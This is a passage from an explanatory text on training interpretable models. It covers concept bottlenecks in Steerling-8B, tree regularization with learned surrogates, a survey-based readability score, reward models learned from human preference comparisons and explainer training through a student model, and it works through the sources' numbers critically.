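The concept loss compares the known concepts the model detects with labels on the training text. Each label applies to a short passage without marking which word it belongs to, so the program computes the probability that the concept appears at least once in the passage. If the model gives a concept probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three positions, the combined probability is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. The model can match the label by detecting the concept at any one position.

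The reconstruction loss keeps the residual small by training the unknown concepts to account for whatever the labeled concepts leave out. The independence loss penalizes correlations between the labeled and unknown concepts. Without it, an unknown concept could duplicate a labeled one, and a reader would underestimate how much the labeled concept mattered. Both losses update only the part of the network that produces the unknown concepts.

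A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. For example, the "sports" concept might encode a person's gender if that helps the model predict the next word. To discourage this, the program replaces the model's detected concepts with the correct labels throughout early training, then does so less and less often.

#### Where the labels come from

Madsen and colleagues used other models to label the training text because there was too much for people to label by hand. It contains about 11 billion passages, so at the earlier rate of 10 seconds and 8 cents per answer, even one answer per passage would take about 31 million hours and cost $880 million. A language model first wrote short descriptive tags for 44 million passages, producing about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model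 named the remaining clusters, and merging near-duplicates left more than 33,000 concepts. The researchers then trained a smaller model to label the rest of the text.

A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster. To check for this, the researchers showed nine people the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. The participants recognized an idea in the words in 55% of their 303 answers and judged the words incoherent in 17%.

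Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a five-point scale, without knowing who or what had written them. The machine's names scored 3.98 on average and names written by other people scored 3.50, while names borrowed from related but different concepts scored between 2.08 and 2.72. So the machine is about as good as people at naming these groups of words. These ratings didn't measure whether the names help anyone understand what Steerling-8B is doing.

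#### Does interpretability grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues trained families of smaller models, varying the compute by up to a factor of about 1,000. They report that four measures of interpretability improved as compute increased. They also used the trends in the smaller models to predict the full model's scores.

| Measure | Better when | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
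| Errors in detecting concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between known and unknown concepts | Lower | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Share of a prediction that comes from concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it favors (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The developer reported these results, on measures it designed itself. The first two measures are also terms in the training objective, and the reconstruction loss pushes up the third. Larger models usually get better at whatever their objective rewards, so the improvement in these scores with scale isn't surprising.

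The detection error is especially hard to interpret because it is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In one test, the labeling model assigned about 8 concepts to each passage. If the training labels are similarly sparse, a program could give every concept the same small probability, whatever the text, and still score about 0.0023. An error of 0.002 could be a real improvement on that, but it doesn't show that the model detects concepts well.

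The share that comes from concepts includes unknown concepts. In the example of the word with a score of 3.5, concepts contribute 3.0, or 86%, but named concepts contribute only 57%. The share can therefore be high even when predictions depend mostly on concepts nobody has named.

The last measure is the most interesting because the objective doesn't reward it directly. A program takes a sample of concepts and lists the words that each one makes most likely, and a language model rates how well those words match the concept's name. An improvement suggests that the concepts affect the output in the way their names describe. But no person used the model to do anything, so the evidence shows only that scores on certain formulas improve with scale, not that larger models are easier to understand.

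The loss in capability seems modest, at least by the developer's account. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This comparison mixes the effect of the concepts with every other difference between the models. The smaller experiments isolate that effect better because they compare models with and without the concept parts on the same data. In those experiments, Madsen and colleagues found a small loss that stayed constant as the models grew. The concept parts make up most of a very small model but only about 4% of Steerling-8B.

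### Choosing how much the formula counts

Once we have a formula, we have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a better score on it. In a weighted sum, $\lambda$ sets this tradeoff. Suppose we have three candidate models, and a lower proxy means a more readable one.

| Model | Loss | Proxy | Total with $\lambda = 0.01$ | Total with $\lambda = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 12 | 0.42 | **0.36** |
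| B | 0.34 | 5 | **0.39** | 0.365 |
| C | 0.325 | 9 | 0.415 | 0.37 |

B has the lowest total when $\lambda = 0.01$, but A has the lowest when $\lambda = 0.005$. B's loss is 0.04 higher than A's and its proxy value is 7 lower, so their totals are equal when $\lambda = 0.04/7$, or about 0.0057. A small change in $\lambda$ near this value can therefore produce a very different model.

Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 means that the designer will accept 0.01 more loss to reduce the proxy by one. Few people have any idea what $\lambda$ should be, and the right value depends on the proxy's units. If the proxy counted weights in thousands instead of one by one, $\lambda$ would have to be 1,000 times larger to have the same effect. A good value for one formula therefore doesn't help in choosing a value for another.

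The weighted sum also never picks C, a reasonable compromise, because C lies slightly above the straight line between A and B on a graph of loss against proxy. At a proxy of 9, the line's loss is about 0.317 and C's is 0.325. Either A or B therefore has a lower total for every $\lambda$, so someone who wanted a compromise could try hundreds of values without finding C.

An accuracy threshold can select C. If the user will accept any loss up to 0.33, A and C qualify, and the rule chooses C because it is more readable. A threshold of 0.31 gives A, and one of 0.35 gives B. But as in Lage and colleagues' search, differences in accuracy among the models that pass don't affect the choice. With a threshold of 0.35, the rule would choose B over C even if C's proxy were 5.01. The sparse transformers do the opposite, minimizing the loss with a limit on the proxy. A limit of 10 would also select C.

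A threshold is easy to apply to finished models, but gradient descent still needs a signal to follow during training. The program can sometimes enforce the limit directly, as Gao and colleagues do when they set small weights to zero. Otherwise, it can adjust $\lambda$ during training. *The Standard Interpretable Model* describes this approach for several requirements at once. Each has its own $\lambda$, which rises while the model violates that requirement. The paper also cautions that a term in the loss only encourages a property locally, whereas building the property into the architecture can guarantee it everywhere. Steerling-8B uses both approaches. Its architecture guarantees the sum of concepts, while its loss only encourages the concepts to match their names.

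A designer can also train models with several values of $\lambda$ and show users the whole trade-off curve. For house prices, Plumb and colleagues plotted prediction error against mismatch for values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.25. Before choosing a model, users can check on such a curve whether a small loss of accuracy would make it much more readable. The trade-off can also change with model size. When Gao and colleagues drew curves for transformers of different sizes, the larger models had smaller circuits at the same loss. *The Standard Interpretable Model* argues that any conflict between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. That claim depends on its formal definition of interpretability, and a user with a different definition could still face a trade-off.

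The main drawback of a curve is that every point requires a separate training run. That is no problem for Plumb and colleagues' networks, which each train in a few minutes. But Steerling-8B's objective has three penalty weights, so trying every combination of five values for each would take 125 training runs of an eight-billion-parameter model. Developers of large models will probably have to draw the curve using small models and hope that it has a similar shape at full size.

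## Training a differentiable stand-in for a measure that has no gradient

When a formula has no gradient, one remedy is to train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the formula's value from the model's parameters. The prediction changes smoothly with the parameters, so gradient descent can use it. Wu and colleagues used a surrogate in tree regularization, which trains a network so that a small decision tree can imitate it. They developed the method between 2017 and 2021 on networks that are tiny by today's standards, but it is still a useful example because every step from the human property to the gradient is explicit.

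### From simulatability to path length

Wu and colleagues wanted simulatability in Lipton's strict sense, so they looked for networks that give almost the same answers as a small decision tree. They measured the tree's size by its average path length, because each question on a path is one step for the person following it.

The program measures a network with parameters $\theta$ in four steps:

1. Run the network on a fixed set of reference inputs and round each predicted probability to yes or no.
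2. Fit a decision tree that reproduces those answers, with a minimum number of examples at each endpoint so that the tree doesn't grow a branch for every oddity.
3. In most of the experiments, prune the branches that do not help on held-out data.
4. Count the questions on each input's path and take the average.

The tree learns to copy the network's answers, whether or not they are correct.

One of the published trees comes from an artificial task with 100 sequences of 50 time steps each. Each time step has 14 binary features, and the network has to give a yes-or-no answer. The tree has three questions and four endpoints.

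| Endpoint | Answer | Questions | Moments | Questions × moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature off | No | 1 | 2,546 | 2,546 |
| First on, fourth off | No | 2 | 1,744 | 3,488 |
| First and fourth on, fifth off | Yes | 3 | 587 | 1,761 |
| First, fourth and fifth on | No | 3 | 123 | 369 |
| Total | | | 5,000 | 8,164 |

The average path length is 8,164/5,000, or about 1.63 questions. This is lower than the four paths' unweighted average of 2.25 because most moments follow the short paths.

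This tree seems to fall short of the rule that generated the labels, although Wu and colleagues say it recovers that rule. The correct answer is yes when the first feature is on and a hidden process is in the first of its five states. The fourth and fifth features are only clues to the state, and the first state turns the fourth feature on half the time. The tree therefore misses about half of the moments when the answer should be yes. It gives the same answer as the network at all 5,000 moments, so the network makes the same mistakes. The tree is a readable account of a network that has learned a cruder rule than the true one.

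The total number of questions in the tree was an obvious alternative to average path length. Wu and colleagues argued that it could penalize an accurate tree that classifies most cases after a few questions and needs more only for a few outliers. When they later tried it on four public datasets, it did worse than average path length. As the penalty grew, the networks tended to switch from a complicated rule to a trivial one, with few compromises in between. The total also varied more, which made it harder for a surrogate to predict. A proxy used with a surrogate therefore needs to be predictable as well as meaningful to people.

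### Training the surrogate

Let $\Omega(\theta)$ be the true average path length and $\hat{\Omega}(\theta, \xi)$ the surrogate's estimate, where $\xi$ stands for the surrogate's own parameters. The surrogate takes the network's entire list of parameters as its input and returns one number. Wu and colleagues trained it on $J$ networks whose path lengths they had already measured, by minimizing

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \left( \Omega(\theta_j) - \hat{\Omega}(\theta_j, \xi) \right)^2 + \epsilon \lVert \xi \rVert_2^2$$

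The first term is the squared error of the estimates, and the second is a small penalty on large weights in the surrogate. The main network then minimizes its ordinary loss plus $\lambda \hat{\Omega}(\theta, \xi)$, with $\xi$ held fixed.

For example, suppose the network had a single parameter $w$, whose last five values were 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the measured path lengths were 2.0, 2.0, 2.6, 2.6 and 3.1 questions. Moving $w$ from 1.0 to 1.001 would probably not change the tree, so the true slope there is zero. But the best-fit line through the five points rises by 2.8 questions per unit of $w$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this line would add 0.028 to the gradient for $w$, pushing $w$ down towards shorter paths. The real surrogate is a small network with 25 hidden units, not a line, but it provides a slope in the same way.

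Each training step of the main network produces a new $\theta$, and measuring its path length gives the surrogate another training example. Early in training, there are too few of these examples, so Wu and colleagues also measured the trees of networks with random weights. They also trained the main network several times without the penalty, from different starting points, and added the parameters from those runs.

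Later in training, the oldest measurements go out of date, so the program keeps only a window of recent networks and regularly retrains the surrogate on them. For the medical and speech data, $J$ was 100. A larger surrogate, with 100 hidden units, predicted the path length extremely well for a few iterations and then quickly became inaccurate.

Surprisingly, 100 examples are enough. The largest sepsis network had 41,400 parameters, and 100 points can show how the path length changes along at most 99 independent directions. In every other direction, the surrogate's slope depends on its random starting weights and on the $\epsilon$ term, unless the extra networks happen to help determine it. The method may work because training often continues in roughly the directions it has recently taken, and the window covers those directions.

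Between retrainings, the surrogate can drift from the true length. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that training may take some bad steps if the network changes suddenly, but they expect the next retraining to correct the surrogate. Later experiments needed several surrogates at once, and the original precautions were not enough, so they also mixed recent parameter vectors in random proportions and measured the path length of each mixture. This reduced the surrogates' mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015, a typical error of about an eighth of a question. The largest squared error fell from 0.987 to 0.298, which means the largest error fell from about one question to about half a question.

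Some of the error arose because the software chose features partly at random when it fitted a tree, so the same network could receive different path lengths from one fit to the next. Fixing the random seed reduced the mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.024. Wu and colleagues also saw the path length swing between high and low when the learning rate was high, while the surrogate in effect memorized the latest values.

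They also tried methods that need only scores, such as estimating gradients from small perturbations. These either took an unreasonable amount of computation or got stuck at solutions that depended on the starting point.

#### The cost in time

On the speech data, one pass took 3,977 seconds with the tree penalty and 2,116 with an L2 penalty, which penalizes the squares of the weights. Wu and colleagues report that retraining the surrogate only once every 25 passes lowers the average to 2,191 seconds. This average spreads the extra 1,861 seconds over 25 passes.

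However, the paper lists the surrogate as being retrained every 25 steps, and a pass through the speech data takes only 15. If one retraining accounts for the whole difference in time, that schedule would add an average of about 1,100 seconds to each pass. The paper's claim that the method takes less than twice as long as L2 also fails on the sepsis data, where a pass took 2,015 seconds with the tree penalty and 822 without it. The extra computing time still costs little compared with paying people to score the model.

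### Accuracy and path length

Wu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

On the parabola task, the tree penalty beat L1 and L2 when the average path was shorter than five questions, because it favours boundaries that a tree can describe with few questions. Each question compares one feature with a threshold, so a tree can only divide the square with horizontal and vertical lines. The tree penalty therefore pushes the network towards a boundary shaped like steps. L2 produces a rounded boundary and L1 a sharper one, but a tree needs many small steps to copy a curve or a slanted line.

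Wu and colleagues used three real datasets. The sepsis records cover 11,786 intensive-care patients, with five outcomes to predict, and the HIV records cover 53,236 patients, with 15 outcomes. The third dataset is the recorded sentences with "stop" sounds. All three were modeled with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward.

The table lists the AUC, then the reported path length, for a network with no penalty, two networks with the tree penalty, and a decision tree trained directly on the data. The medical path lengths are totals over several outcomes.

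| Task | No penalty | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty | Decision tree alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation of sepsis patients | 0.878 at 94 | 0.881 at 61 | 0.675 at 26 | 0.851 at 76 |
| Death of HIV patients | 0.822 at 67 | 0.818 at 54 | 0.758 at 24 | 0.760 at 62 |
| Stop sounds in speech | 0.962 at 69 | 0.900 at 28 | 0.747 at 23 | 0.867 at 59 |

A moderate penalty shortened the paths by a third on the sepsis task and a fifth on the HIV task, with almost no loss of accuracy. In all three rows, the moderately penalized network beat the separate decision tree on both measures. But the abstract's claim that the method simplifies models "without sacrificing predictive power" is too strong, because on speech even the moderate penalty lowered AUC by 0.06, and a slightly stronger one made the network much worse than the decision tree.

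The tree penalty's advantage over L1 and L2 is clearest when paths are short. On sepsis, it gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher at path lengths of 2 to 10, and on speech the gain was similar at lengths of 20 to 30. For predicting whether HIV patients would take their medication regularly, the gain was only 0.03 to 0.05 at lengths of 19 to 25, and all the methods did badly at shorter lengths.

#### What the reported lengths count

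These path lengths are probably not literal counts of questions. In the artificial task with 14 on-or-off features, no path needs more than 14 questions, because asking about the same feature twice would add nothing. But the appendix reports average lengths of up to 37.

The sepsis results have the same problem. Wu and colleagues print the trees for four of the five outcomes at $\lambda = 2{,}000$. The counts in those trees give average path lengths of 3.1, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.2 questions, which total 8.4. The appendix of the earlier paper reports a total of 48.2 for a network of the same size at the same $\lambda$. To match that total, the fifth tree would need an average path of about 40 questions. It is unclear what the larger figures measure, although the appendix also calls the measure "node count" in one place.

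Comparisons between penalties are still meaningful if the researchers measured every network the same way. But the uncertainty makes it hard to tell which networks a person could follow. Wu and colleagues think people may be able to simulate a tree with an average path length of up to 10, but would find one beyond 20 extremely difficult. The speech experiment failed by that standard, because they could reduce the length only from about 60 to 30 before losing too much accuracy. They acknowledge that 30 is "still not interpretable".

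#### Adding a simpler model

Another experiment combined the recurrent network with a hidden Markov model, which assigns each moment to one of a few states and predicts from that state. The network then only had to correct the Markov model's errors. For ventilation, the combination reached an AUC of 0.88 at a path length of 28, while the network alone needed a path length of 60 to match it. On speech, the combination reached 0.929 at a path length of 10.

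These path lengths understate the work needed to reproduce a prediction from the combination, because they cover only the network's correction. A person would also have to work through the hidden Markov model, which on speech had 50 states and would have about 5,200 parameters by itself.

#### What the doctors thought

An expert on sepsis treatment found that the trees helped him understand what the networks might be doing and whether to trust them. He considered the ventilation tree sensible because it relied on oxygen supply, breathing rate and blood gases, which all reflect how well a patient is breathing. His doubts about the mortality tree led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. For HIV, clinicians confirmed that the amount of virus at the start and the number of earlier treatments helped predict whether patients would keep taking their medication.

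These comments suggest that the trees can help experts check a model. But only a few doctors took part, and the researchers did not time them or test whether they could predict the network's outputs. The experiments therefore don't show how much a shorter path length helps people.

### When the tree and the network disagree

A doctor who follows the tree may get a different answer from the network's. Fidelity, the share of test cases where the two agree, ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 on the medical tasks and was 0.85 on speech. It was 0.81 for deaths in hospital, so the tree's prediction differed from the network's in nearly one case in five.

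Fidelity can also be high simply because the network nearly always gives the same answer. One of the printed sepsis trees predicts whether a patient will need a high dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The network gives the same answer for 98% of the records behind that tree, so a tree with no questions, which always gives that answer, would agree with the network 98% of the time. For outcomes like this, agreement on the rare answer would be more informative.

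Wu and colleagues do not want perfect fidelity, because they hope the network will use its extra flexibility on difficult cases that a small tree would get wrong. This makes sense for accuracy, but the explanation is then most likely to fail on the cases where a doctor might need it most. The program can at least run both models on each new patient and, when they disagree, warn the doctor that the tree does not explain the prediction.

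Alternatively, one can discard the network and use the tree, which makes the explanation always correct but may reduce accuracy. In one sepsis experiment, trees that imitated a penalized network predicted better than trees of similar path length trained directly on the data. Training the network may therefore be worthwhile even for someone who only wants a good tree.

The trees were fairly consistent between runs when the penalty was strong. On the artificial task, seven of ten runs from different starting points produced the same tree structure, and the other three produced similar trees. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape. Consistency matters because users would have little reason to trust an explanation that changed every time someone retrained the model.

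### A separate tree for each region

When no single tree is both small and faithful, the regional version of the method fits a separate tree in each of several regions chosen in advance, such as surgical and cardiac patients. The regions share one network, but each has its own path length and surrogate.

The obvious penalty, the sum of the regional path lengths, can make the network oversimplify the easy regions. Suppose region A needs one question and region B needs five, and each question adds 0.1 to the objective. If the network gives every patient in A the same answer, A's path length drops to zero and the penalty falls by 0.1. If the ordinary loss rises by only 0.08, the objective still falls by 0.02, so gradient descent could push the network toward ignoring the differences between patients in A. Wu and colleagues found such solutions in a small test with two regions.

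Penalizing only the region with the longest path removes this incentive. The longest path is five questions whether or not A collapses, so collapsing A saves nothing and still costs 0.08. (The papers call this an L0 penalty, though mathematicians normally call a maximum the L-infinity norm.)

A strict maximum is hard to train with because only one region affects the gradient at a time. Training can shorten the paths in one region while another gets worse, then switch to the second and undo its earlier progress. Sparsemax is a compromise that gives weight to the worst few regions and none to the rest. It sorts the path lengths from longest to shortest, $\Omega_1 \ge \Omega_2 \ge \dots \ge \Omega_R$, and finds the largest $k$ for which

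$$1 + k\,\Omega_k > \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Omega_i$$

It then computes a threshold and the weights:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Omega_i - 1\right), \qquad p_r = \max(\Omega_r - \tau,\ 0)$$

For path lengths of 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0, the condition holds for $k = 2$, since 10.2 is greater than 9.6, but fails for $k = 3$, since 7 is less than 11.6. The threshold is $(9.6 - 1)/2 = 4.3$, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The penalty therefore acts on the two complicated regions together and does not affect the easy one. Softmax, a more common smooth substitute for the maximum, would give weights of about 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03, so it would still penalize the easy region somewhat. Wu and colleagues found that softmax simplified such regions too much.

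A test of the idea used five rectangles placed side by side, some slightly higher than others. The network had to learn their outline from 250 points, 5% of which had the wrong label.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 17.9 |
| L2 | 0.855 | 16.1 |
| One tree for everything | 0.845 | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 0.917 | 10.1 |
| Sparsemax over regions | 0.931 | 8.2 |

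Sparsemax gave a more accurate network with shorter paths than the sum did. The comparison with a single tree is less fair, because the regional methods were given the positions of the rectangles, which are a large part of the answer. Real users will sometimes have such knowledge, but the regions they supply must be good.

For sepsis, intensive-care doctors suggested two divisions, by severity of organ failure and by type of care unit. Regional penalties again gave better accuracy at short path lengths. Wu and colleagues showed nine of the resulting trees to an intensive-care specialist, who found that the regions matched how he thought about patients. He confirmed that mental status should be a key factor in predicting ventilation, and asked whether oxygen could appear higher in the tree. He also noticed that the trees for sedation and ventilation were similar, and suggested new regions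 that accounted for ventilation.

This last suggestion is a good use of human judgment, since the specialist could improve the specification after seeing what it produced. But each revision requires another training run. Adding regions also makes each measurement more work. With five outcomes and five care units, the program has to fit 25 trees per network.

### Why the method is hard to scale

Wu and colleagues demonstrated tree regularization on networks with up to a few hundred units. Larger networks are harder partly because trees, like masks, are difficult to use when single input values have no clear meaning. In tests on small images, the researchers gave the tree the average brightness of boxes of various sizes, while the network still used the pixels. They doubt that such boxes would be enough for richer images, and speech would need completely different features.

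The surrogate also scales poorly because it takes every parameter of the network as an input. With 25 hidden units, its first layer needs 25 weights for each parameter, which is about a million for the largest sepsis network but would be 200 billion for a language model with eight billion parameters. Training the surrogate would also require storing 100 copies of the language model. A surrogate could avoid this growth by taking the network's answers to the reference inputs instead of its parameters, because the tree depends only on those answers.

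## Learning the score from people's answers, or from a model that takes their place

The surrogate in tree regularization learned to predict path length, a proxy that Wu and colleagues chose. A model can also learn to predict what people do. Researchers ask people a limited number of questions, fit the model to the answers, and use it to score as many candidates as training requires. Alternatively, they can skip most of the questions and give the person's task to another model.

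### A readability score from a survey

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, wanted a readability score for models written as mathematical formulas. They generated 1,000 random formulas and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Half of the questions tested simulatability by asking people to pick the closest output for given input values, or the graph that matched the formula. The other half tested decomposability, for instance by asking whether the output stays bounded as one variable varies over an interval. People also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

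In about 35 days, 334 people answered eight questions each. The 2,672 answers averaged fewer than three per formula, too few to score each formula separately. Virgolin and colleagues therefore described every formula by four counts and pooled the answers for formulas with identical counts. The counts are the formula's size (the total number of variables, constants and operations); the number of operations; the number of non-arithmetic operations (such as sines); and the number of times one non-arithmetic operation is applied directly to another. Dropping groups with fewer than 10 answers left 73 samples.

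The target for each sample is the share of correct answers times the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If people get 80% right with an average confidence of 0.75, the target is 60%. A linear model fitted to the 73 targets gave

$$\text{score} = 79.1 - 0.2\,(\text{size}) - 0.5\,(\text{operations}) - 3.4\,(\text{non-arithmetic}) - 4.5\,(\text{nested})$$

The table applies it to two formulas, counting a sine of a cosine as one nested pair.

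| Formula | Size | Operations | Non-arithmetic | Nested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 76.2 |
| $\sin(\cos(x))$ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 66.2 |

A search for the smallest formula would pick the second, but the learned score ranks the first higher. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds two parts and one operation. Taking the sine of a whole sum lowers it by 4.1 points, and taking the sine of a cosine lowers it by 8.6. These penalties seem reasonable, since most people can add up a long list of numbers but few can work out $\sin(\cos(2))$ in their heads.

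However, the score is rough. On held-out samples it had an $R^2$ of 0.545, so it accounted for a little over half of the variation between groups of answers. Its average error was 26%, larger than the ten-point gap between the two formulas in the table. The survey formulas were also fairly small, so a score for a formula with 100 parts is an extrapolation.

Multiplying by confidence is also questionable. A formula that everyone answers correctly with medium confidence gets the same target as one that people answer with complete confidence but get wrong half the time. The second is more dangerous, because people who misunderstand it don't know they have.

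#### Searching with the score

Virgolin and colleagues used the score in an evolutionary search for formulas that fit data. The search started with 1,000 random formulas, then recombined and altered the better ones for 100 generations. It needed no gradient, so it could use the score even though the score consists of counts and has no slope. Gradient descent could use the score only with a smooth version of each count.

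Each run scored about 100,000 formulas, so 50 runs on each of 13 datasets needed about 65 million scores. These were all learned from 2,672 human answers. At 8 cents per answer, asking one person about each formula would have cost about $5.2 million.

The search kept every formula that no other formula beat on both accuracy and readability, so a single run produced a trade-off curve. The researchers compared it with a search that minimized formula size instead of using the learned readability score. Near the accurate end of the curve, they report that the learned score led to significantly lower error on new data for 9 of 12 datasets, although their table lists 13 datasets.

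But formulas at the same position on two different curves need not be equally readable. On a dataset called Tower, the typical formula found with the learned score had a training error of 0.290, against 0.373 for the size-based search, and lost 3.8 points for complexity instead of 8.4. On a dataset about airfoils, its error was also lower, at 0.501 against 0.566, but it had 13 parts instead of 5 and was harder to read by the learned score's own measure, losing 5.5 points instead of 2.3.

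Virgolin and colleagues suspect that the errors are lower because a score with four components lets more formulas survive than a score with one, and this diversity makes the search less likely to settle early on a poor solution. If so, an invented score with four components might have reduced the error just as much, and the accuracy results are weak evidence for the value of asking people. They looked at some of the resulting formulas and considered them at least as readable as those from the size-based search, but they did not run a second survey to check whether readers agreed.

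### Reward models

Four counts are enough for short formulas, but nobody knows which counts would capture the clarity of a paragraph or the grace of a movement. A reward model avoids this problem because it is a neural network that takes the whole output as input and learns what matters. The standard method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs to do things that people could recognize but not easily define.

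People found it easier to compare two clips consistently than to give each one a number, so the researchers asked only which of two clips was better. The reward model has to turn those choices into numbers. Suppose it gives outputs A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. The method assumes that the probability of a person preferring A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B)$$

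Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the sigmoid. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

Training then looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss:

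$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \log \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B)$$

Here A is the output that the person preferred in each pair. For example, suppose a reward model gives two explanations scores of 1.0 and 0.5. It predicts that a reader will prefer the first with probability 0.62. The loss is 0.47 if the reader does and 0.97 if the reader prefers the second. When the reader prefers the first, the slope of the loss is −0.38 for the winner's score and +0.38 for the loser's, so gradient descent moves the two scores apart. It moves them less as the prediction becomes more confident. When a reader calls the two equally good, the method counts half a win for each, which pulls the scores together.

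Only differences between scores affect this loss, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the scores to average zero before using them, which also avoids the noisy gradients that large scores would cause in the score-function estimator. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never goes above 0.95 and a single careless answer cannot produce a very large loss.

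#### How few answers it took

The program being trained, called the agent, acts in its simulated world, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts. Meanwhile, people compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the reward model keeps learning from their answers. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its world.

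On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, which the researchers knew but hid from the agent. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so each task or game required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers for a game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

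In the most relevant result, researchers trained a one-legged simulated robot to do a backflip. They had no formula for a good backflip, but they could recognize one. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could do backflips repeatedly and land upright each time. A vague property needs to be translated in the same way, from something people can recognize into a number that a program can compute at every step.

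The clips had to show enough for people to judge them. In the game Q*bert, the agent never beat the first level with human feedback, possibly because its short clips are confusing. People also had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. The early clips contained nothing like those rallies, so the reward model had not learned to give them low scores.

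Developers now use the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model to write answers that score well. The problem in Pong also occurs here, because the language model's answers change as it trains.

Readers could train a reward model for clarity by comparing pairs of explanations. At 8 cents each, 5,500 comparisons would cost $440. Recording which explanation helped readers predict the explained model's behavior correctly would probably be better than asking which one they liked, since people do not always prefer the explanations that help them most.

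Such a reward model would still score only what the language model writes. A model could write very clear explanations while its inner workings remained as hard to understand as before. The survey formula doesn't have this limitation, because the people surveyed read the model itself. To score a neural network itself, a reward model would need a description of the network as input, and people would need a way to judge that description.

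### Training explanations through a student

If a good explanation is one that helps someone predict a model's answers, a second model can take that person's place, and its accuracy in predicting those answers can serve as the score. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea into a method called Scaffold-Maximizing Training.

The method has a teacher, a student and an explainer. The teacher is the finished model that people want to understand, and training leaves it unchanged. The explainer gives each part of the teacher's input a weight for how much it mattered, such as a high weight for the word "dull" in a negative film review. The student is another network, which tries to learn the teacher's behavior from a small number of examples. It minimizes

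$$L_{\text{sim}}\big(S_\theta(x),\ T(x)\big) + \beta\, L_{\text{expl}}\big(E_S(x),\ E_\phi(x)\big)$$

where $S_\theta(x)$ is the student's prediction and $T(x)$ is the teacher's. The first term penalizes the student for disagreeing with the teacher. The second penalizes it for relying on different parts of the input from those in the explanation, with $E_S$ for the student's own weights, $E_\phi$ for the explainer's and $\beta$ for how much the explanation counts.

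Training then adjusts the explainer's parameters $\phi$ to minimize $L_{\text{sim}}$ on other examples, for which the student gets no explanation. So explanations lower this loss only if they teach the student something that carries over to new examples.

To find the gradient, the program must compute how a change in the explanation would have changed the student. Suppose the student has one parameter $s$, the weight it gives to one word, which starts at 0. The explanation gives that word a weight of $\phi = 0.5$, and the explanation term is $(s - \phi)^2$. If we ignore the other term, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the student to $s = 0.2\phi = 0.1$.

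Suppose the teacher uses a weight of 1, so the student's error on new examples is $(s - 1)^2$. At $s = 0.1$, the error is 0.81 and its slope with respect to $s$ is $2(0.1 - 1) = -1.8$. Since $s$ rises by 0.2 for each unit of $\phi$, the error's slope with respect to $\phi$ is $-1.8 \times 0.2 = -0.36$. This slope is negative, so the explainer should recommend a larger weight. Following the student through hundreds of steps would take too much computation, so Fernandes and colleagues look only one step ahead and update the student and the explainer in turn.

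The explainer is small. The teachers were transformers, whose attention heads compute weights for how much each part of the input draws on the others. The explainer combines these weights and learns only how much each head should count, which took 48 numbers for film reviews. The researchers used sparsemax to make most of those numbers zero, and the softer alternatives they tried usually produced poor students.

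#### What the students learned

The experiments compared learned explanations with five fixed methods. For reviews and images, the table shows how often the student agreed with the teacher on new cases. For the third task, predicting translation quality, it shows the correlation between the student's scores and the teacher's.

| Task | Examples for the student | No explanations | Best fixed method | Learned explanations |
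|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 500 | 81.7% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| Film reviews | 2,000 | 84.8% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Images | 2,250 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
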